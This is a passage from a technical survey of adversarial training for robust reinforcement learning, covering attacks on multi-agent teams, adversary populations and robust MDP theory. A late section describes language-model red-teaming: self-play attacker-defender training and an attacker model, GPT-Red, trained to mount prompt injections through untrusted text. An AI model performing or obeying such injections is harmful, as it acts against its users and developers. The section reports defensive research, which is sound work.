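A policy with the highest average always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The expected reward at step $t$ comes from adding and multiplying the players' probabilities, so it is continuous in their policies. After discounting, its size is at most $\gamma^t$ times the largest reward, so later steps matter less and less, and the total is also continuous. So is the lowest total that the adversaries can force. The set of joint policies is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum.

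The best policy depends on where the team starts. If the original game always starts in state 2, the best policy is for one agent to pick A and the other B, which earns 100. The same policy earns nothing if the game starts in state 1 instead. A designer who uses this criterion therefore needs a realistic estimate of the starting probabilities.

Finding the policy is also harder than proving that it exists. McMahan and colleagues' hardness result for false observations applies even to a single agent. Han and colleagues search for a good policy with the RMA3C algorithm, which trains three kinds of neural network. Each agent has an actor that chooses its actions and an adversary that chooses its false observations. A critic estimates the team's future reward from the true state and all the actions. At each training step, the adversaries alter the observations, the actors choose actions based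 on them, and the critic learns from the result. The algorithm then adjusts the actors to raise the critic's estimate and the adversaries to lower it. After training, the agents need only their actors and their own observations.

Han and colleagues tested this on the landmark task, where rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. They compared RMA3C with MADDPG and MAPPO, two standard methods for training teams, and with M3DDPG, which prepares agents for hostile behaviour by others. Without an adversary, these three methods earned between −391 and −382. Under attack by learned adversaries, they earned between −572 and −516, while the RMA3C team earned −401. The largest relative gain came on a task in which two agents must tell each other where to go. Under attack, the RMA3C team earned −50 on this task, compared with −109 for MAPPO.

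The adversaries in these tests came from RMA3C's own training, so its agents faced familiar opponents. Nobody trained new adversaries against the finished agents, so the results may overstate how robust they are. The tests also show that an attacker can harm a team while knowing little about it. The adversaries from RMA3C's training lowered the reward of a different team, trained with MADDPG, from −389 to −538. Random noise, which uses no knowledge of the agents, lowered it to −488, about two-thirds of that drop.

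He et al. trained teams with a similar actor-critic method. In nearly every test with learned adversaries, these teams earned more reward than teams trained with MADDPG or M3DDPG. Without perturbations, however, they did best in only one of five scenarios.

### Attacks on the agents that come to help

The adversaries described so far choose their perturbations from the current state alone. An attacker can also plan a series of attacks around the way a team responds. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that existing attacks on teams typically hit one agent at a time, and that each attack is unrelated to the next. In a team trained against such attacks, the other agents learn to help the victim. The Wolfpack attack first hits one agent and then, over the next few steps, the agents that respond.

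This attack replaces the agents' actions but not their observations, so it falls outside the state-adversarial Markov game. The attacker picks the first victim at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team. It then predicts which other agents will change their behaviour most in response and attacks those. A separate network predicts how the episode will continue and favours starting points where the whole series of attacks would do the most damage. The number of attacks per episode is limited.

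Lee and colleagues tested the attack in six battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. Every team started from the same kind of agent, trained with a standard method called QMIX for one million steps, and then trained for three million more. The researchers compared an ordinary QMIX team with several defences:

- RANDOM trains against random attacks.
- RARL trains against an attacker that adapts to the team.
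- RAP draws its attackers from a group.
- ROMANCE trains against varied attackers that each target one agent.
- ERNIE penalises sensitivity to altered observations and actions.
- WALL, their own defence, trains against Wolfpack attacks.

The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over the six scenarios. The attackers in the "single-agent attack" column are the kind that ROMANCE trains against.

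| Training | No attack | Random attack | Single-agent attack | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| RANDOM | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

ROMANCE was the best of the older defences against single-agent attacks, but its win rate dropped from 87.5% to 59.1% against Wolfpack. The simplest defence, training against random attacks, did slightly better at 63.5%. WALL's lead over ROMANCE was widest in a battle between two groups of three marines, where WALL won 90.8% of games and ROMANCE won 34.8%. In another battle with three units a side, the single-agent attack was stronger than Wolfpack: the ordinary team won 72.4% of games against it and 84.4% against Wolfpack.

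Part of Wolfpack's strength comes from attacking more agents, since the limit applies to the number of steps attacked, however many agents are hit. With three responding agents and three follow-up steps, one Wolfpack attack can alter ten actions in four steps, while an attack on one agent at a time can alter four. The choice of targets and timing also matters. The attack did less damage when Lee and colleagues chose the follow-up victims and the timing at random. Choosing the agents closest to the first victim was also less effective than choosing those most likely to respond.

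WALL trains a team in the ordinary way, but against the Wolfpack attacker. In one replayed battle, the attack began at step 6 and hit the responding units from step 7 to step 9. The ordinary team lost all its units, while the WALL team won because its remaining units backed up and protected those under attack. WALL also did best against the random and single-agent attacks, so it had learned more than how to counter one tactic. The attackers in the test came from separate training runs but followed the same design, so a differently planned series of attacks could still expose weaknesses.

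*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, by Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), also concentrates training on the moments when a team is most vulnerable, but it deals with malfunctions. Constant failures during training can make the team too cautious, while random failures may miss the moments that matter. The method, MARTA, adds two players to a game of $N$ agents. A "Switcher" decides when a failure happens and which agent fails, and an adversary controls what the faulty agent does. The team learns to recover from failures in the states where they would hurt its performance most. MARTA can be added to standard training algorithms.

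### Keeping the adversary unpredictable

A team trained against an adversary that always finds the same weakness learns to fix only that one. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this in their own method, where choosing the first victim at random generally produced more robust teams than choosing the agent whose failure would hurt the team most. Teams also became less robust when the attacker concentrated too heavily on a few critical steps or spread its attacks too evenly.

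In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary alongside the team to alter the agents' observations in varied ways. One part of the adversary, the "director", chooses how the agents' behaviour should change, and another, the "generator", searches for false observations that would cause that change. Liang and colleagues' mixed attacks on single robots divide the task similarly. Zhou and colleagues' director is new in being trained both to lower the team's reward and to keep its own choices random, as measured by entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely.

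A one-step example shows why this helps. Suppose one way of misdirecting an agent causes the team a loss of 10 and another causes a loss of 9.8. An adversary trained only to maximize damage always picks the first, so the team never learns to handle the second. If the adversary is also rewarded for entropy, its best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{L/\alpha}$, where $L$ is the team's loss and $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness. With $\alpha = 1$, it picks the first option 55% of the time and the second 45%. If the second option caused a loss of only 5, the adversary would pick it less than 1% of the time. The team therefore trains against a range of harmful attacks and spends little time on weak ones.

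A loss function also measures whether the generator's false observations have the intended effect, by comparing the change in the agents' behaviour that the director specified with the change that occurred. Zhou and colleagues proved that the director's policy converges to a global optimum and leads to the optimal adversary. In StarCraft II and simulated driving, teams trained with their method withstood several kinds of perturbation better than teams trained with earlier methods, and still performed very well without perturbations.

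### When the attacker's aim is unknown

All these defences train against an adversary whose aim the designer has chosen, usually to minimise the team's reward. A real attacker may have another aim, such as delaying one particular vehicle in a fleet. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models uncertainty about the attacker's aim as a Bayesian game, in which some players don't know what the others want. The attacker's "type" represents its aim and can take a continuous range of values.

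In such a game, the team starts with a probability for each type and revises these probabilities during the episode. Suppose the team thinks an attacker is equally likely to want collisions or delays. An attacker that wants collisions would steer a vehicle towards a teammate 80% of the time, and one that wants delays would do so 20% of the time. After seeing one such manoeuvre, the team should raise the probability that the attacker wants collisions to 80% and take more care to avoid them. But the attacker can foresee this and may behave like the other type at first to hide its aim.

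Kazari and Dán therefore look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the observed behaviour by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. A continuous range of types makes this equilibrium difficult to compute, since each type could have its own best attack. Kazari and Dán address this by grouping the possible attack policies by how well they perform.

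## Training against many opponents in turn

A walking robot may face a north wind one day and a south wind the next. An adversary population models this variety by having the agent face one adversary in each episode without being told which. Unlike the members of a joint adversary, these adversaries never combine their perturbations, so once the agent's policy is fixed, the population does no more damage than its strongest member. Populations are useful because they change what the agent learns during training.

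### One learned opponent

The simplest method uses a single opponent that learns alongside the agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, call it alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta \min_\phi R(\theta,\phi),$$

where $R(\theta,\phi)$ is the expected discounted reward of an agent with network parameters $\theta$ against an adversary with parameters $\phi$. Training repeats two steps:

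1. Hold the adversary fixed, run a batch of episodes, and adjust the agent to raise its reward.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run a new batch, and adjust the adversary to lower the agent's reward.

The adversary's network outputs a shift to the observation, and the algorithm clips it to keep it inside the perturbation set. In the experiments, the two sides took turns making one update each.

For each training method, the researchers trained 21 agents, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's average reward under the strongest of six kinds of attack, which together included hundreds of adversaries. Agents "with memory" use a network that carries information from one step to the next.

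| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Training against a learned opponent made agents much more robust than ordinary training did, but ATLA without memory trailed the penalty on all four robots. According to the paper's text, ATLA was ahead on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's own figures contradict this. Combining the learned opponent with the penalty gave the best results on all four. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that the two methods address different weaknesses. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, while the opponent exposes bad decisions that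 remain even when the network is smooth.

### Why one opponent may not be enough

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the south, the robot learns to push back against it. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may fall over, and a wind from the north makes this worse.

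Suppose the wind is $w = 1$ from the south or $w = -1$ from the north, and the robot counters it with a force $x$, with loss $(w-x)^2$. Against a constant south wind, the best choice is $x=1$, which loses nothing. The same choice loses 1 in still air ($w=0$) and 4 in a north wind. Choosing $x=0$ loses 1 in either wind and nothing in still air. This is the lowest possible worst-case loss, but training against only one wind rewards the robot for countering that wind fully instead.

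Making the adversary random doesn't necessarily help, because standard policies draw a new random action at every step. Over 100 steps, independent random pushes of 1 or −1 typically add up to a net push of about 10, whereas a steady wind of strength 1 adds up to 100. The robot would learn that the wind roughly cancels out. To prepare for a steady wind from an unknown direction, it has to train against an adversary that picks a direction at random and keeps it for the whole episode.

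Nor does it help to let the adversary learn, if each side responds only to the other's latest policy. The wind turns north, the robot pushes the other way, and the wind turns south again. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. Suppose the adversary starts with rock:

- The agent's best response is paper.
- The adversary's best response to paper is scissors.
- The agent switches to rock, and the adversary to paper.
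- The agent switches to scissors, and the adversary returns to rock.

After six responses, both sides are back where they started. Each new choice beats the opponent's latest one, but the agent is no better prepared for choices the opponent has dropped. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that Lloyd Shapley described such cycles in 1964. ATLA makes small updates instead of computing complete best responses, so it may not cycle this neatly, but nothing in its objective keeps the agent able to handle old opponents.

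### Drawing the opponent at random

Vinitsky and colleagues' method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), trains the agent against $n$ adversaries with the objective

$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta,\phi_i).$$

At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one adversary uniformly at random to play the whole episode. After a batch of episodes, the agent learns from all of them, while each adversary learns only from those it played in. The adversaries start with different random parameters, and the algorithm does nothing else to make them differ. If the agent learns to counteract one adversary, another can gain by attacking from a different direction.

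RAP's adversaries perturb the agent's actions, not its observations. Each adds its own command to the agent's motor command, and this addition is limited to a quarter of the agent's range.

To test whether agents had learned only to beat their own opponents, the researchers swapped adversaries between separate training runs. Agents trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but very low rewards against adversaries from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries still performed well against unfamiliar ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because each adversary in a population gets less training and may be weaker. The researchers therefore also tested the agents on robots with altered friction, which no adversary had controlled. The table gives average rewards over eight such tests.

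| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries worked better than training against one on every robot, with a large gain on Hopper and almost none on Ant. Five adversaries worked better than three only on HalfCheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, and the reward rose as they went from one adversary to three, then generally declined. They kept the total amount of training constant, so with eleven adversaries, each got about an eleventh of the experience. The agent may have learned to exploit badly trained opponents, but the researchers did not establish that this caused the decline.

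Agents trained without an adversary, on randomly chosen masses and friction, sometimes did just as well. They scored 1,636 on Hopper and 3,613 on Ant, slightly more than any RAP agent. On HalfCheetah they scored only 3,656, because they had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of all other conditions.

It is also unclear whether the benefit requires several adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a single adversary might do as well if it received a random signal. In the wind example, one adversary that sees a coin toss at the start of each episode could produce a steady north wind on heads and a steady south wind on tails.

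### Concentrating on the worst opponents

A uniform average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that one of ten adversaries is much more dangerous than the other nine, and that three policies earn the following rewards:

| Policy | Against the dangerous one | Against each of the others | Average of all ten | Average of the worst three | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | **91** | 70 | 10 |
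| B | 50 | 90 | 86 | **77** | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

RAP's objective ranks A highest, even though A nearly fails against one opponent. The worst-case score alone ranks C highest, even though C scores much lower against the other opponents in exchange for gaining 10 against one that may never appear. The average of the worst three scores ranks B highest.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, built this compromise into a method called ROLAH. With a "herd" of $m$ adversaries, its objective is

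$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I_k(\theta)} R(\theta,\phi_i),$$

where $I_k(\theta)$ contains the $k$ adversaries against which the current agent earns least. Setting $k=m$ gives RAP. In each round, the algorithm estimates the agent's reward against every adversary and trains only the worst $k$. It then ranks the adversaries again and trains the agent against the new worst $k$. The experiments used ten adversaries with $k=3$.

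Dong and colleagues estimate how large a herd must be. They define the distance between two adversaries as the largest difference between the rewards that any one agent policy earns against them. If every possible adversary lies within $\varepsilon$ of some member of the herd, the herd's most damaging member comes within $\varepsilon$ of the worst possible damage. They conclude that about $r_{\max}/\varepsilon$ members are enough, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the distance between any two adversaries. But in their theorem this number is a minimum size for the herd they construct, so the theorem doesn't establish that it is enough. If adversaries can differ in six independent ways, and each takes ten settings to cover, the herd may need a million members.

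A further theorem does give a sufficient number, for a fixed agent and a herd drawn at random. Let $p$ be a lower limit on the chance that one random adversary comes within $\varepsilon$ of the worst damage. All $m$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the herd contains a good enough adversary with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.05$, 59 adversaries give 95% confidence, while ten give only 40%. For adversaries that are large neural networks, $p$ may be tiny, since random parameters rarely produce a strong attack. The guarantee also covers only one agent policy, and the policy keeps changing during training.

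ROLAH therefore trains its adversaries instead of relying on random ones. Dong and colleagues also proved that if $k=1$ and the adversaries can learn, the herd's objective has the same solutions as the objective with one adversary. Any advantage in that case must come from the search, where several adversaries are less likely than one to get stuck on a weak attack.

The adversaries in these experiments push on points of the robot's body, which alters its dynamics. For each finished agent, Dong and colleagues trained new adversaries from scratch with ten random seeds. The table gives the agents' normalised rewards with two learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO.

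| Robot and algorithm | One adversary | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

ROLAH was clearly ahead in five of the six comparisons, though many scores varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RAP did barely better than training against a single adversary. On Hopper, switching from TRPO to PPO improved the agent trained against one adversary more than adding nine adversaries did, so a weak result with one adversary may be due to poor training rather than too few adversaries.

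These results don't carry over directly to false observations, which also force the agent to guess the true state.

### Adding best responses to a growing set

RAP and ROLAH keep changing their adversaries. An adversary that once exploited some weakness may move on, and the agent may then forget how to deal with it. The double-oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, avoids this by keeping every earlier strategy unchanged. Each side starts with a small set of strategies, and every round has three steps:

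1. Find an equilibrium of the game in which both sides may use only the strategies in their sets.
2. For each side, find the best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, from among all possible strategies.
3. Add these best responses to the sets, and stop if neither side would gain from using them.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss costs 1, the method finishes in three rounds if both sides start with rock.

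| Round | Strategies in each set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No improvement possible |

In round 2, both sides play paper because it beats rock and ties with itself. Scissors is the best response to paper, and a player who kept only the latest strategy would play scissors every time and lose to rock. Here rock is still in the opponent's set, so playing only scissors can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which no strategy can exploit.

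Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to neural networks. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response. The algorithm plays policies against each other to fill in the table of rewards, then computes the equilibrium from it. The final agent is usually a mixture that draws one of its stored policies for each episode, so an opponent that knows the probabilities still can't tell in advance which policy it will face.

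The GRAD method of Liang and colleagues is a version of PSRO. They proved that it reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a limited length, the number of actions is finite and each trained response is close enough to the best one. Until the method converges, every round adds a deterministic policy that neither set of strategies already contained. The number of such policies is finite but can be very large. A task with 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic memoryless policies, and in the worst case the method has to add them all.

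Besides the mixed attacks described earlier, Liang and colleagues tested GRAD against attacks on actions alone. When these attacks could change freely from step to step, GRAD's reward on Humanoid was 17% higher than that of the best competing method. GRAD also coped with some changes that its adversaries had not produced. On a Hopper with stiffer leg joints, for example, it scored 2,692, compared with 2,359 for the better of two agents trained to withstand errors in the simulator. Training took about 20 hours on one GPU for the simpler robots and 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

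### Training without a separate adversary

Training against learned opponents takes more experience. ATLA roughly doubles the amount needed because the agent and the adversary require separate episodes. Old episodes are also hard to reuse, because they show how an earlier agent fared against an earlier adversary.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, found a way to avoid the adversary's separate training. Whatever the agent loses, the adversary gains, so an estimate of the agent's future reward is also an estimate of the adversary's, with the sign reversed. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), uses the agent's own value estimates to work out which false observations would hurt it most. In one version, the adversary shows observation $\hat s$ in state $s$ with probability

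$$\nu(\hat s \mid s) \;\propto\; p(\hat s \mid s)\, e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\tau}.$$

Here $p$ is uniform over the perturbation set, $V(s,\hat s)$ is the agent's estimated future reward if it sees $\hat s$ in state $s$, and $\tau$ is the weight on randomness. Zhou and colleagues' entropy reward produces the same exponential weighting in attacks on teams. A second version, VALT-EPS, mixes the worst observation with uniform noise.

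VALT builds on SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. The table gives the lowest average score across all attacks, with the number of training steps, in millions, in brackets.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, using PPO | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| SAC agent, alternating with a PPO adversary | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
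| SAC with sensitivity penalty | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| VALT, exponential version | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |

The exponential version beat ATLA on every robot with between a twentieth and a sixth of the training steps. However, it wasn't always the most robust. The penalty alone did better on Walker2d, and a PPO agent with the penalty scored 3,196 on Ant. The Hopper results are weak evidence of the value of opponents, since an SAC agent with no protection still scored 2,979. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that alternating training did badly with SAC because two learners are hard to keep in balance, and that the randomness in VALT's adversary makes learning more stable.

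### Keeping the task solvable

An opponent can also be too strong to learn from. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even when an adversary heavily corrupts its observations. On the bridge, the same corruption makes it fall whatever policy it follows, so it learns nothing about how to cross. Weakening the attack everywhere would let the agent cross the bridge but make the open ground too easy.

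Their solution is to vary the strength of the attack from state to state. For a given state and action, let $Q$ be the highest expected reward an agent could earn without an attack, and let $Q_{\text{worst}}$ be the highest it could earn under the strongest permitted attack. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

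If $Q$ is 100, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must still allow the agent to get a reward of at least 68. If the strongest attack doesn't reduce a well-prepared agent's reward, $Q$ and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ are equal and the adversary can use its full strength.

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how readily the agent takes a safer route. Roughly, switching is worthwhile when the gain in worst-case reward exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in undisturbed reward. With $\alpha=0.6$, a safer route that lowers undisturbed reward by 10 has to raise worst-case reward by more than 15.

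The exact $Q$ values are unknown in a large task, so Schott and colleagues train a network to estimate the reward under attacks of different sizes. A standard gradient method gives the direction of the attack. The algorithm then finds the largest size that should preserve enough reward and draws the actual size at random around that scale, so stronger attacks occasionally occur.

They tested this on HalfCheetah with false observations, starting from an agent that could already run. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size were robust at that size but much less so at others. Agents trained against random sizes were robust across a wider range, but less strongly. The agent trained with $\alpha=0.6$ earned more than the randomly trained one at every size tested, and also when there was no attack. The evidence is narrow, with one robot and three training runs per setting, and the main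 comparison used the same attack method for training and testing.

### Language models that attack and defend

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They collect harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards and train the model to resist them, but it may then resist only attacks like those collected. Several groups now train an attacker model together with the model it attacks.

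Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, first released in 2025. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and automatic judges score the result. The model learns both roles from these scores. Some requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

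The paper proves that at an equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, as measured by the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and that unsafe answers score below zero. The defender could refuse every time, so its score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt produced a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt. The guarantee depends on the reward model's accuracy, and the scores used in training include terms that the theorem omits. Training also may not reach an equilibrium.

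Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few kinds of attack, while self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by their meaning. In models with prior safety training, self-play cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95%.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its attacker on a much larger scale. GPT-Red mainly attempts prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, causes a model to act against the wishes of its user or developer. The attacker can alter only a designated part of what the defender reads, much as an adversary in an SA-MDP must stay inside its perturbation set. The attacker earns a reward for a valid, successful attack, and the defender earns one for resisting while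 completing its original task.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because once one method worked, training gave it no incentive to find others. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to find each one's weaknesses. This reverses the roles in RAP, since the population now consists of defenders. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored its approach to each model.

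OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test where GPT-Red could query its target repeatedly, fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. On types of attack and task held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Earlier models had also trained on attacks from precursors of GPT-Red, and no experiment isolates how much the variety of defenders contributed. The 4% figure may also overstate GPT-5.6's robustness, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test.

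## When changing over time makes an adversary stronger

An adversary population gives the agent a different opponent in each episode. A single adversary can also change its rule during an episode. It might push a robot's position reading to the left for a hundred steps and then to the right, or do nothing until the robot starts to turn. Such an adversary has many more strategies than a stationary one, which applies the same memoryless rule at every step, but the extra strategies often don't let it do more damage.

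### No gain against a fixed memoryless agent

Suppose the agent has finished training, its policy $\pi$ is memoryless, and the adversary may show any observation in $B(s)$ whenever the true state is $s$. As before, $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ is the agent's value under the strongest stationary attack. Now suppose the adversary can also base its choices on the episode's full history, the current time step and random draws.

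Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, let $s_t$ be the current state, and let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$. Whatever the adversary shows next must come from $B(s_t)$, and $\tilde V_\pi(s_t)$ is already the minimum over that set. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_t + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s_{t+1}) \,\big|\, h_t\bigr] \;\ge\; \tilde V_\pi(s_t).$$

Applying this inequality to the first $H$ steps in turn gives

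$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R_t\Bigr] + \gamma^H\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde V_\pi(s_H)\bigr] \;\ge\; \tilde V_\pi(s_0).$$

The second term approaches zero as $H$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and values between 0 and 100, it is below 0.005 after 1,000 steps. The agent's expected total is therefore at least $\tilde V_\pi(s_0)$ against every adversary, and the best stationary attack already reduces it to that level.

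*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the same argument to show that memory doesn't help in an ordinary discounted MDP, and the adversary's problem is an MDP of this kind. An attack now uses up nothing the adversary will need later, and the agent reacts to a given observation the same way at step 5 and at step 500. The observation that does the most damage in a state is therefore the same every time the agent reaches that state.

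The proof fails if the agent has memory, because an earlier false observation can then affect its current action. It also fails if a limit links the steps, so that the perturbation at one step restricts those at later steps, or if the agent keeps learning, so that $\pi$ changes.

In episodes of fixed length, the best attack can depend on the number of steps left, so it counts as stationary only if the state includes a clock. Suppose an adversary can either reduce the agent's reward by 1 immediately or steer the agent into a state where it will lose 3 at the next step. The second attack is better except at the last step, when only the first does any harm. An adversary that can't see the current state may also gain from memory, since past events help it work out where the agent is.

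### Adversaries that alter the dynamics

The adversary in a robust MDP chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. For example, $\mathcal{P}$ might describe how a robot moves on every floor from slippery to rough. An adversary that changes its choice over time can be much stronger than one that keeps it constant, even against an agent that has no decisions to make.

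Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, A and B, in which the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The adversary controls all movement with one switch. The first setting sends the agent to A from either state, and the second sends it to B. The adversary may also use any random mixture of the two settings.

Suppose the agent starts in A and $\gamma = 0.99$, so it can earn at most 100. A constant adversary that sends it to A with probability $\lambda$ makes it stay put with probability $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$ at every step after the first. This probability is at least 1/2, so the agent earns at least about 50. An adversary that alternates between the two settings moves the agent at every step, so the agent earns nothing.

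The constant adversary would like to send the agent to B from A and to A from B, but no single setting does both. If each state had its own switch, a constant adversary could also reduce the reward to zero. This independence between states is called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is *s-rectangular* if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state separately, so that

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s \in S} \mathcal{P}_s,$$

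where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the options for state $s$. It is *sa-rectangular* if the adversary can also choose separately for each action within a state.

The earlier proof also works when the adversary chooses transition probabilities from a closed s-rectangular set instead of choosing false observations. An adversary that sees the current state therefore gains nothing against a fixed memoryless policy by changing its rule over time or remembering the past. The perturbation sets in an SA-MDP have the same structure, since choosing a false observation in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another.

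### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

Dynamic programming solves a long task by repeatedly solving one-step problems with the Bellman operator. For a fixed policy in a robust MDP, it finds the worst transitions out of each state separately and combines the results. In the one-switch example, it would return a value of 0. This is correct for a changing adversary but far too low for a constant one, which can't combine the two worst settings.

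Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this problem affects every closed, convex uncertainty set that isn't s-rectangular. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.) Dynamic programming gives the right value only if one member of $\mathcal{P}$ is the worst for all states simultaneously. If $\mathcal{P}$ lacks some combination of the options for separate states, there are rewards for which choosing the worst option separately in each state would do more damage than any member of $\mathcal{P}$ can.

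The theorem requires dynamic programming to work for all rewards. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, dynamic programming also works for some other sets. Suppose the agent in the switch example earned 1 for being in A, wherever it went next. Sending it to B would then be the worst choice from both states, and one switch would do as much harm as two. The same reasoning covers *r-rectangular* sets, in which the transitions are fixed mixtures of several factors that the adversary chooses separately. But in these cases each policy has the same worst-case value as it would under a rectangular set, so the more elaborate model is no less pessimistic.

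Without rectangularity, even finding the worst constant rule for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows that the problem becomes easier if the adversary may change its rule after seeing each state. Then only its options in the current state matter, so $\mathcal{P}$ effectively expands to the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The easier calculation can give a much more pessimistic result, as in the drop from 50 to 0.

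### Guessing the wind

So far the agent's policy has been fixed. When the designer can choose a policy with memory, a constant adversary has a new disadvantage, because the agent may infer the adversary's rule.

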